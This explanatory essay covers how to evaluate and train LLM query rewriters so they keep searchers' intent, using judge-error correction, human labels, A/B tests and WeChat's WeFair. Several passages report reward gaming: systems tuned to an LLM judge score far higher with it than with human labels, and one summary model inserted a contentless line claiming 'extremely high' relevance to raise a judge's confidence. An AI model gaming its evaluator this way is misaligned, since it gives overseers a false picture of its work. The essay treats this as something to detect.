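*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a 1978 formula that corrects the measured rate of drift for the judge's errors. If a judge catches 90% of drift and wrongly flags 3% of good outputs, a measured rate of 8% corresponds to a true rate of about 5.7%. Roughly a third of the flagged outputs are fine, because good outputs far outnumber bad ones.

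The team has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from human ratings, which adds uncertainty that many reports leave out. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 outputs and people check a random 400 of them, of which about 23 have drifted. The variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives an interval of about ±2.1 percentage points for the corrected rate. The 400 human ratings alone would give ±2.3, so the 10,000 machine labels add almost no precision when used this way.

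The judge's error rates also go out of date. If training teaches the rewriter a kind of drift that the judge tends to miss, $s$ might fall from 90% to 60%. If the true drift rate were 10%, the measured rate would then be 8.7%, and correcting it with the old error rates would give an estimate of 6.6%. Each new version of the rewriter therefore needs fresh human ratings.

### The dispute over machine relevance judgements

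Search researchers have argued since 2023 about whether language models can replace the people who label documents as relevant or irrelevant to a query. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) makes perhaps the best case that they can. Hired labellers have to guess what a searcher wanted, just as a model does. Drawing on experience at Microsoft's search engine Bing, the researchers collected careful feedback from real searchers and chose the model and prompt that agreed with it best. The model's labels were as accurate as human labellers'. A model chosen this way may be closer to people's intent than a hired labeller. However, just paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's accuracy unpredictably, so the method still depends on good feedback from searchers.

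The largest early test came from the 2024 round of TREC, an evaluation organised by the US standards institute NIST. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) ranked 77 sets of search results twice, using labels from NIST's assessors and then labels from GPT-4o. It compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. On nDCG@20, τ was 0.89, so the rankings differed on only about one pair in 18. The study concluded that machine labels can replace human ones for comparing systems overall. Having people edit or filter the machine's labels brought no obvious benefit.

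Agreement was much weaker on individual queries, where τ averaged 0.55. This matters because an audit of intent has to identify which types of request go wrong, and an average doesn't show that.

Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalysed the same data in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. The high overall τ comes partly from weak systems that are easy to tell apart from the strong ones. Among the 20 best systems, τ fell to 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order. A builder choosing between two good versions of a rewriter is also comparing strong systems. People had judged only 27 queries, though, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

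Their main objection is circularity. Judging whether a document is relevant is the same task as ranking documents by relevance, so a developer can build the judge into the system it will later grade. Clarke's team had entered a system built to do this, and it came 5th with machine labels and 28th with human labels. The researchers then simulated every system using the judge as its final reranker. Results also improved when scored with human labels, so the judge was a good ranker, but it was no longer a useful measure. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with machine labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels, and the two kinds of label gave different orders for seven of the ten pairs among the top five systems.

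*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog and colleagues) found that a language model judge favored rankings by language models even though no one was trying to game it. The paper compared these rankings with a near-ideal one built from human relevance labels. On one dataset, the near-ideal ranking scored 0.89 against human labels and the best model scored 0.75, but a Gemini judge gave them 0.86 and 0.95. The comparison is a little unfair to the judge, because a ranking built from human labels is bound to do well when the same labels grade it. Still, a judge that scores every model-based ranking above the near-ideal one would be a poor guide to which system people prefer.

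More recent results support both sides. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) cites τ values from about 0.73 to 0.90 for machine judges that graded whole systems on related tasks. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that machine labels ranked systems much as people did on some measures, including nDCG@10, but not on precision or recall in the top ten. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, machine and human ratings correlated at only 0.21 to 0.35, and rewrites that improved scores from the judge used to select them didn't always improve scores from an independent judge.

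Many of these experiments used older models, and today's judges probably make fewer mistakes. That weakens the objection about accuracy more than the one about circularity, because training on a judge's scores rewards outputs that exploit whatever mistakes remain. Machine labels seem good enough for ranking very different systems that nobody tuned to the judge. They are least reliable for a model trained on that judge's scores, as LinkedIn's 2.4-fold overstatement suggests.

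An LLM judge can stand in for people if it played no part in training and, on the current model's outputs, agrees with raters about as often as raters agree with each other. *NormasTCU* (2026) shows a practical way to test the second condition. It had people and language models grade the same 812 pairs of queries and documents, then counted how often a model's grade fell within the range of the human grades. Even a judge that passes this test can't settle a close comparison by itself.

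### Combining machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses many machine labels to sharpen an estimate from a few human ones, without trusting the machine to be right. The estimate is

$$\hat d=\bar h+\lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{all}}-\bar g_{\text{checked}})$$

where

- $\bar h$ is the drift rate that people found in the outputs they checked;
- $\bar g_{\text{checked}}$ is the share of those same outputs that the judge flagged;
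- $\bar g_{\text{all}}$ is the share that the judge flagged among the many outputs nobody checked;
- $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge gets.

Suppose people check 400 outputs and find drift in 7%. The judge flags 10% of those 400 but only 8% of 10,000 others, so the checked sample probably contains, by chance, more than its share of outputs with drift. With $\lambda=1$ the estimate falls to 5%, and with $\lambda=0.6$ it falls to 5.8%.

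A biased judge does not bias the estimate, because the judge's bias appears in both $\bar g$ terms and cancels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this holds for any fixed $\lambda$, and that a well-chosen $\lambda$ makes the estimate at least as precise as human ratings alone. For the judge that catches 90% of drift and wrongly flags 3% of good outputs, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.6, which narrows the interval from ±2.3 points to ±1.6. With human ratings alone, that precision would require checking about 860 outputs instead of 400.

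The gain from adding a model's labels to human ratings depends on how well the model's choices match people's. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's choices with human ones on about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers and found 68% agreement. If each side wins about half the time, labels from such a model help only as much as collecting about 15% more human ratings, however many labels the team adds. The paper proposes using the model's labels only for comparisons where a second model predicts that the first will agree with people.

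PPI also rests on assumptions that are easy to break:

- The checked outputs must be a random sample of the ones the estimate is about. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased when the two groups differ, as they would if the ratings came from last month's rewriter. The 1978 formula survives a change in how common drift is, but only while the judge's error rates stay the same.
- The choice of what to check mustn't depend on earlier results unless the method allows for it. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of this work assumes a fixed sampling scheme, though newer versions relax that. A team that sends people only the outputs its judge was unsure about can't use the simple formula.
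- The human ratings count as the truth. If raters never learn that the traveller wanted a city hotel, PPI will estimate the raters' mistaken opinion very precisely.

### What clicks and repeat searches can miss

The three usual measures of how people behave after a search are the click rate, the reformulation rate (how often people search again in different words) and the abandonment rate (how often they leave without clicking). Each has a flattering explanation and a less flattering one:

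| Change | Flattering explanation | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More clicks | The results are better | The titles are more tempting, or people open more pages before finding a good one |
| Fewer reformulations | The first search worked | People gave up or settled for less |
| Less abandonment | More people found something | The results page no longer shows the answer, so people have to click for it |

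All three measures can look good even when a search fails. If the rewritten query leaves out the dog, the traveller may click on a hotel because of its photo, discover that it doesn't take pets, and phone a friend for advice. The log records a click, no second search and no abandonment.

Reading the measures together rules out some explanations. If people reformulate their requests less often but abandon them more often, that suggests they are giving up. Measures that take effort from the person or come later, such as bookings, cancellations and complaints, are harder to improve by accident. They are also slower and rarer, and a booking still doesn't prove that the hotel was the right one.

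### Reading an A/B test

An A/B test randomly gives some people the new version and others the old one, so a difference in behaviour that is too large to be due to chance must come from the change. This is much stronger evidence than comparing this month's clicks with last month's, but it can't show that the measure reflects people's intent.

In a two-week test of job search at LinkedIn, Arora and colleagues replaced hand-built text about members with machine-written summaries. Clicks rose 1.48% and applications 1.2%, while dismissals relative to applications fell 1.8%. The last two figures are reassuring, since applying for a job takes effort and dismissing one suggests dissatisfaction. But the model that wrote the summaries was trained with a reward based on the same kinds of behaviour, so the test mainly shows that the gain carried over to live use. Ren and colleagues found fewer reformulations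 as well as more clicks in their test on WeChat.

An average gain can hide harm. Suppose people click on 10% of results before the change, and a 1.48% relative rise takes that to 10.148%. The average would be the same if clicks rose by 2% in 99% of searches and halved in the other 1%. On a site with ten million searches a day, the change would make 100,000 of them much worse, but the test would still show an overall gain.

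Breaking the results down by type of request can reveal this, but the team should choose the types and the main measure before the test starts. If it checks 20 types afterwards, at least one will probably show a statistically significant change by chance. The test should also include a group whose queries go through as typed, because comparing a new rewriter with an old one can't show whether either is better than no rewriter.

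The A/B test and the audit work best when run on the same traffic. Raters can compare the two versions' outputs for a random sample of requests from the test. If clicks and drift both rise, the new version is probably sending people to something appealing that they didn't ask for.

### Swapping in a different machine consumer

Another check is to send the model's outputs to a program that wasn't used in its training. Gains that come from expressing the request well should usually carry over to the new program, while gains that come from exploiting a quirk of the training program should shrink or disappear.

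Arora and colleagues trained a model to write summaries from which a second language model could predict a LinkedIn member's job applications. They then gave the summaries to other LinkedIn systems. A production model that predicts engagement improved from 0.743 to 0.769 on AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Adding the summaries to the retrieval stage raised recall in the top ten by 3%. The summaries were therefore useful to systems other than the one that had scored them.

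One of their reward designs, which rewarded the second model's confidence, produced the kind of text this check should expose. One summary included the sentence "The relevance score for these job types is extremely high". That sentence contains no information about the member and would be useless to a program that matches skills to vacancies, but it could easily make a language model more confident.

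For a query rewriter, the test needs the typed query and ideally a human rewrite for comparison. These are invented nDCG@10 scores:

| Query | Retriever used in training | Unfamiliar retriever |
|---|---|---|
| As typed | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Human rewrite | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Model's rewrite | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The human rewrite helps with both retrievers, while the model's rewrite helps only with the one it trained on. This doesn't prove that the model lost anyone's intent, because wording that suits one retriever can hurt another without any change of meaning. People should read the rewrites whose results differ most between the two retrievers. These are likely to contain more errors than a random sample, so they are good for finding problems but not for estimating how common they are.

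A rewriter can also pass the test without preserving what the person wanted. Two retrievers trained on the same labels may share the same bias, so both can return good beach resorts for someone who wanted two nights in the city.

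## Bringing human judgement back into training and use

An audit can show that a rewriter drifts, but stopping the drift requires changing the training or giving people a way to correct the result. WeFair, the query rewriter for short-video search on WeChat, is the most detailed recent attempt to change the training. Its last training stage rewards the model only for agreeing with how people reworded their own searches.

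### Learning from people's own rewordings

People often fix a failed search by rewording it. Someone types "crepe cake", clicks on nothing, then types "crepe cake eating videos" and watches one of the results. The second query is a rewrite of the first by the only person who knew what the first one meant. Ren and colleagues collected pairs like this from four weeks of WeChat's logs, keeping those where the person clicked no video after the first query and watched one for more than ten seconds after the second.

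Many such pairs only show someone moving on to a new topic. Simple rules removed about half of them, including pairs with almost no characters in common. Three language models then voted on whether the second query kept the subject and task of the first and added something useful. Another vote decided whether the person's earlier activity supported the added detail. About a third of the remaining pairs, 138,000, passed both votes.

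If a pair passed the first vote but the person's history didn't support the new detail, it could become an example of a query to leave alone. A model can't work out a detail that appears nowhere in its input, and training it to try would teach it to invent details. Queries that had worked as typed supplied further examples, bringing the total to 461,000.

Training has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to predict searches from people's earlier activity, using 1.5 million examples, and then to produce their rewordings.
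2. DPO brings in what people watched. The model writes 64 candidates for each query. A candidate can win if its top ten results include a relevant video that the person went on to watch, and can lose if its top 100 include none. The person's own rewording also serves as a winner.
3. GRPO rewards exact agreement and nothing else.

The reward in the final stage is

$$R(y,y^*)=\begin{cases}2 & \text{if } y=y^* \text{ and } y^* \text{ is a rewording}\\ 0.5 & \text{if } y=y^* \text{ and } y^* \text{ means "leave it alone"}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

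where $y$ is the model's output and $y^*$ is the target from the logs. Leaving a query alone earns less because it is much easier to get right. If both earned the same, the model could collect plenty of reward by rarely rewriting anything.

The crepe cake search shows why the second stage, DPO, isn't enough. If the person watches a recipe later that evening, the rewrite "how to make crepe cake" might retrieve it and be preferred in a DPO comparison, despite drifting from the original search. In the final stage, that rewrite gets no reward.

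Suppose 4 of the model's 32 sampled outputs are "crepe cake eating videos". Each gets a reward of 2, so the group's mean is 0.25. WeFair doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the four get an advantage of +1.75 and the other 28 get −0.25. "Videos of people eating crepe cake" would be among the 28, although it means the same thing. If none of the outputs match, the model learns nothing from that query.

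### Why such a strict reward worked

This looks wasteful. The finished model with two billion parameters matched the person's exact wording on only 26% of the requests that needed a rewrite, while an LLM judge accepted its rewrites on 84%. So Ren and colleagues also tried giving credit for near misses. They added up to 0.5 for a rewrite that resembled the person's wording, retrieved a video the person later watched, or satisfied a reward model. Every version started from the same fine-tuned model, skipped the DPO stage and used the same total amount of data:

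| Final reward | Overall accuracy | Acceptable rewrites where one was needed | Queries correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement only | 70.35% | 78.93% | 55.37% |
| With similarity | 46.62% | 65.39% | 13.81% |
| With later viewing | 46.14% | 63.47% | 15.85% |
| With a reward model | 48.56% | 68.20% | 14.24% |
| With a reward model that must approve four times | 50.84% | 69.99% | 17.37% |

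Overall accuracy is the share of all requests where the model either wrote an acceptable rewrite or correctly left the query unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 55.48%, higher than reinforcement learning with any of the extra rewards.

Ren and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the outputs each reward reinforced. On a sample of 500 queries, every output that the strict reward favoured was correct, compared with 64% to 83% for the other rewards. The strict reward also discouraged many good outputs, since the judge accepted about 28% of the ones it penalised. But a false penalty probably does less harm than a false reward here, because it occurs only when the same group contains an exact match for the model to move towards.

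Part of the gap may have a simpler cause. The bonus raised the average reward for rewriting, while the reward for leaving a query alone stayed at 0.5. Suppose a rewrite matches exactly 23% of the time when one is needed, and another 45% of rewrites are close enough to earn the bonus. Under the strict reward, rewriting has the higher average reward when the chance that a query needs it is above 52%. With the bonus, that threshold drops to 42%. A model trained this way would rewrite more of the queries it should leave alone, as the last column shows. Raising the reward for leaving queries alone might have recovered some of the loss, but probably not all of it, because the extra rewards also led to fewer acceptable rewrites where one was needed.

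What people watched was still useful earlier in training. Adding the DPO stage before the strict reward raised overall accuracy from 70.35% to 72.81%.

### How much less WeFair drifted

Two other rewriters of the same size, AWHCP and WeWrite, drifted on 14.88% and 16.45% of the requests that needed a rewrite, about three times WeFair's 5.36%. WeWrite was the system WeChat already used. AWHCP comes from online shopping, and the team had to replace its data and search feedback, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

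Gemini 3.1 Pro drifted on fewer of these requests (4.16%), but it tried to rewrite only 76.5% of them, compared with 94.5% for WeFair. Per attempted rewrite, the drift rates were almost the same, at 5.4% for Gemini and 5.7% for WeFair, which is a good result for WeFair because it is small enough to run on every search.

In a ten-day A/B test against WeWrite, WeFair raised the click rate by 2.95% and the rate of views longer than ten seconds by 2.59%, and cut repeat searches by 2.35%, all in relative terms. That version also used an extra retrieval method. Without it, the two rates rose by 1.95% and 2.28%, and repeat searches fell by 1.63%. These figures are a fairer estimate of the rewriter's own contribution.

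WeFair's training data is only loosely "human feedback", though, because the targets are logged behaviour and language models decided which of it to keep. The data leaves out people who gave up after a failed search and people whose second attempt also failed, and their intent may be the hardest to recover. The second query can also reflect the first page of results, since someone who sees only recipes may settle for a recipe.

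The drift figures also depend on an LLM judge. It agreed with people 96.6% of the time, but only on Gemini's outputs.

### What only the searcher knows

*CoRe*, the paper on TikTok's rewriter, is more pessimistic about human labels. It argues that no annotator can reliably judge which of two rewrites better serves the user's intent, and that the only real evidence is how the ranking system responds to the rewrite.

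They are probably right about a stranger judging a single rewrite. A stranger who reads "crepe cake" can't know whether the person wants a recipe, and could only guess even with the full viewing history. But annotators who disagree about single items can still be useful for comparing whole systems. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared two pools of people who had labelled the same items. The pools reached opposite verdicts on 29.8% of the items but ranked the models identically. There were only a few models, though, and the pools might have ranked a longer list of closely matched models differently. *CoRe*'s own developers used human raters to compare search results before and after launch.

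Their argument also applies only to outside annotators. The person who searched knows what they needed and which constraints they left out, and can often recognise a wrong result at once. But they usually don't know which wording suits the retriever. In ConvSearch-R1's tests, machine-written queries put the right passage near the top more often than human rewrites did.

Exact human wording may be a better target on WeChat than elsewhere, because WeChat looks up stored results for the rewritten query and is more likely to have them for a query that people really type. A site without stored results might do better to use people's rewordings to work out what they wanted, then test which wording makes the retriever find it.

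### Other points where people can step in

Suppose someone types "sofa for small flat" on a furniture shop's site, and a rewriter turns this into "compact two-seater sofa". The shopper has room for three seats but lives up a narrow staircase, so the sofa has to come apart. The shop also has an assistant that can place orders. Human judgement could enter this chain in several places:

| Point of entry | Cost | Delay | What it can't catch |
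|---|---|---|---|
| Logged rewordings | Mining and screening the logs | Weeks of logs, then a training run | The needs of shoppers who gave up |
| Votes on results | A click from the few who bother | Weeks or months, then a training run | Suitable sofas that never appeared |
| Annotators' preferences | Wages for each label | Days or weeks, then a training run | The staircase, which annotators don't know about |
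| Simulated shoppers | Computing time | Hours | Anything that only the real shopper knows |
| A clarifying question | A few seconds from everyone who gets one | The search waits for an answer | Needs that the question doesn't touch |
| A visible rewrite with a way back | Space on the screen | None | A rewrite that looks right but finds the wrong things |
| The original query kept active | A second search | Milliseconds | Constraints that the shopper never typed |
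| Approval before an order | The shopper's attention, every time | The order waits | Mistakes that the summary leaves out |

#### Votes and preference labels

Even a small number of votes can help. *Lean Finder* (Lu, Emond and colleagues, 2025) describes a search engine for theorems in mathlib, the main Lean library. Visitors to its website could vote individual results up or down, or compare the results of two unnamed search engines. The team combined these votes with GPT-4o's judgements of results for questions from a Lean forum to create 1,154 training examples, each with a query, a better result and a worse one. They then trained the retriever on these examples with DPO.

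Five experienced Lean users then ranked five systems on real questions from GitHub. They put the trained version in their top three on 81.6% of valid ballots, compared with 76.7% for the version without this training. The gain is promising but small, at about 14 ballots in 283. On synthetic questions with a known answer, the trained version ranked that answer first less often (54.4% of the time, down from 58.1%), so a team that looked only at retrieval scores would have rejected the change.

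The votes also needed interpretation, because a vote for one engine doesn't show which of its results helped. GPT-4o had to pick those out. In a test on 100 of these votes, it agreed with users on 58 of the 63 clear preferences but on only 15 of the 37 votes for "tie" or "both bad". Lu and colleagues discarded the "both bad" votes because they don't identify a better result. A shop should at least count them, since they are the clearest sign that a search has failed.

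Paid annotators can help more when they can read the missing detail. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2023) worked on query rewriting for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, in *Improving Contextual Query Rewrite for Conversational AI Agents through User-preference Feedback Learning*. If a user says "turn on the guest bedroom light" and then "one hundred percent brightness", the rewriter has to add the light to the second request. The team trained a reward model on annotators' labels and some hand-written rules, then used it to pick a better and a worse rewrite for each of 400,000 conversations.

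The team tested the result on 20,000 human-annotated conversations. DPO improved rewrite accuracy by 4.5% over supervised fine-tuning, a variant that gradually weakens the reference model's influence improved it by 6.6%, and PPO improved it by only 0.9%. The rate at which rewrites omitted a key detail, such as which light, fell by 14% with DPO and 18% with the variant.

This method makes efficient use of a limited number of labels, but it also spreads the annotators' misreadings across all 400,000 examples. It suits Alexa because the earlier request names the light. But an annotator reading "sofa for small flat" would probably approve of "compact", and the reward model would then learn to score it highly.

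#### Simulated shoppers

In *MiniELM*, Nguyen, Mohan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to simulate shoppers instead of collecting human feedback. Given an invented customer profile, the original query and the products returned by a rewritten query, the model predicted how many of those products the customer would click on, add to the basket and buy. These predictions, along with scores for relevance and variety, helped determine which of two rewrites was preferred in each DPO comparison.

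The simulated shoppers weren't very realistic. For the Llama version of the rewriter, predicted purchases rose from 46.8% to 50.3% of the products listed, but real customers rarely buy half the products on a results page. During similar training, the rewrite of "red necklace" became "affordable red necklaces for women". Nguyen and colleagues consider such additions generic enough to preserve the original intent, but these would not suit someone looking for an expensive necklace for a man.

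The same simulated shoppers supplied part of the reward and part of the evaluation, so the evaluation couldn't reveal what those shoppers missed. *Aligning Language Model with User Search Intent in Query Reformulation* also relies on preferences that a language model generates. An invented profile contains no information about the person who is searching now, so simulation is best for finding obvious failures before real people see them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding real feedback.

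#### Asking before searching

A clarifying question can add a fact that no log contains, if the person can answer it. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), models asked questions about a search without seeing the full intent behind it. When they had only one round, 60% to 70% of their questions were answered "unknown" because the hidden intent didn't cover them. One round still reliably improved on the original query. More rounds helped if the later questions were about something new that the hidden intent covered.

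Suppose the shop asks "Does it have to fit through a narrow door or staircase?" and 35% of shoppers give a useful answer. If each useful answer raises the chance of finding the right sofa from 60% to 90%, the average gain is 10.5 percentage points. If a failed search wastes a minute of the shopper's time, the question saves about six seconds on average, little more than the time it takes to answer. The question is clearly worth asking if failure means sending back a sofa.

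Answering clarifying questions may also make people less careful, because it can raise their confidence more than it improves the response. In a user study, *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who had answered such questions felt better understood and reported less need to double-check the response. But they rated the responses only slightly more useful, at 5.6 compared with 5.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

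Some systems have the model answer its own questions. Cao, Li and Zhu (2025), in *ICR*, trained a model to alternate between asking a clarifying question and rewriting the query, using retrieval scores to choose the training examples. The model scored an MRR of 31.4 on the TopiOCQA conversations with BM25, compared with 28.3 for AdaCQR and RetPO. This works when the answer is already in the conversation, but the furniture shop's model could only guess if it asked itself about the staircase.

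#### Showing the rewrite and keeping the original

The shop could print "Showing results for compact two-seater sofa" above the results, with a link to search for the typed words instead. Search engines have long done this for spelling corrections. A click on the link corrects the search immediately and gives the developers a label from the person who knew what the query meant.

In one of WeChat's live cases, someone typed "anggwe", and WeFair changed it to "angew" because the person had been reading articles from the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie*. The older system had returned videos about Engwe, an e-bike brand. The change was probably right, but a chemist who wanted an e-bike would need a way to see and undo it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their own system would give shoppers and sellers little insight into how it changes queries.

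The number of people who click the link will understate the problem, because many won't notice the line or will blame the shop's stock. A rewrite can also look harmless, so the sofa shopper might well accept "compact two-seater sofa" and only later wonder why none of the sofas came apart.

Keeping the original query in use protects people who never look at the rewrite. WeChat normally ranks videos by their relevance to both the original query and the rewrite. If the model gives more than a 6% probability to leaving the query unchanged, the ranking uses only the original. This safeguard takes little extra computation, because the model calculates that probability anyway. *CoRe* similarly trains its model to prefer the original query when that query scores well above every sampled rewrite.

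These measures don't always preserve good results. In another live case, someone typed "education account" to find the account of a particular city's education bureau. WeFair's rewrite mentioned an education bureau but left out the city. The older system had ranked videos from the right account first and second. With WeFair, none of them appeared in the top six, even though the original query still counted in the ranking.

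#### Approval before an action

Approval makes sense when a mistake is expensive. Let $d$ be the share of orders that don't match what the shopper wanted, $c$ the share of those that the shopper would catch at the approval step, $L$ the time lost to one bad order and $t$ the time it takes to check an order. Approval saves time overall if

$$d\,c\,L>t$$

With $d=5\%$, $c=50\%$ and a ten-second check, a bad order has to waste more than 400 seconds, or about seven minutes, for the check to save time. Returning a sofa takes far longer than that, but recovering from poor search results usually doesn't.

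The weak point is $c$, the share of bad orders that shoppers catch. If they start approving orders out of habit and catch only 5% of the bad ones, the threshold rises to more than an hour. In *Is That Clear?*, participants rated incorrect responses only 0.35 points less useful than correct ones, so people may overlook many mistakes even when asked for their opinion.

The approval screen should therefore show consequences, as the worked examples for the library volunteer do. "Arrives in one piece, 95 cm wide" would remind the shopper of the staircase, while "Order compact two-seater sofa?" probably wouldn't.

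### Spending 1,000 judgements

Suppose the furniture shop gets 20,000 searches a day and can afford 1,000 human judgements, each one person's verdict on one item. It already uses a rewriter and wants to train a new one on shoppers' rewordings.

It shouldn't spend the judgements on training examples, because the logs supply those more cheaply. If 2% of searches produce a candidate pair and one in six survives screening, as on WeChat, four weeks of logs would yield about 1,900 rewordings. That is far fewer than WeFair's 138,000, but *Lean Finder* improved with 1,154 examples. The judgements are more valuable for checking whether the logged pairs mean what they seem to mean and whether the new rewriter is better:

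| Judgements | Who gives them | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Two trained raters, who both read the same 50 rewrites | Whether the definition of drift is clear enough to use |
| 200 | Trained raters, with one verdict on each logged pair | Whether the two queries express the same need |
| 600 | 300 shoppers, who each judge the old and new rewrites of their own search | Whether the new rewriter drifts less |
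| 100 | Shoppers about to place an order through the assistant | Whether the order breaks a firm requirement |

Most of these items get a single verdict, which may seem to contradict recent advice. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) found that about 1,000 annotations can be enough for a reproducible comparison, but that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. In the underlying study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), the smallest adequate annotation budgets almost always had more than ten raters per item.

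The right split between raters and items depends on what the team wants to measure. Korn and Welty recommend more raters to capture a range of opinion, and more items to check whether a model matches the majority verdict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

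Much of the data behind the advice to use many raters comes from questions on which people legitimately differ, such as whether a comment is toxic. For questions like that, even 1,000 judgements may be too few. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for raters' individual habits raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 on one toxicity dataset. But ten strangers might all agree on "compact" for the sofa shopper, and their agreement wouldn't show what the shopper needed, because only the shopper knows that.

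Trained raters have to give the 200 verdicts on logged pairs, because those shoppers are no longer available. If the raters find that 10% of the pairs join two different needs, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. At that rate, the team should tighten its screening before making exact agreement the reward.

Because each shopper judges both rewrites, 300 shoppers give the team an 80% chance of detecting a rise in drift from 5% to 9%, provided that the two versions mostly drift on the same searches. A drop as large as the one from WeWrite to WeFair would be obvious, but a change from 5% to 6% would be too small to detect, so a tie wouldn't prove that nothing got worse.

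The shop should ask these shoppers right after they search, in random order and without saying which rewrite is new. If one in ten answers, the shop needs to ask 3,000 people, which takes three days at one request per 20 searches. Shoppers who have left in frustration won't answer, so the measured drift will probably be too low for both versions, though the comparison between them should be less affected.

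The team may then want an LLM judge to extend the shoppers' verdicts to more searches. *AltRA-Test* (2026) can check whether a judge is good enough when each person labels only a few items. In its simulations, inadequate judges passed less than 5% of the time. However, the test needs more items when labels are yes-or-no or when each item has few ratings, and both would be true of the shop's data. It also can't detect a bias that the people and the judge share.

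The last 100 judgements are of the assistant's orders. Even if none of those orders breaks a requirement, the true rate of bad orders could be about 3%. At that rate, a ten-second approval check that catches half of the bad orders would be worthwhile whenever a bad order wastes more than about 11 minutes of the shopper's time, so the shop should keep the approval step for sofas.
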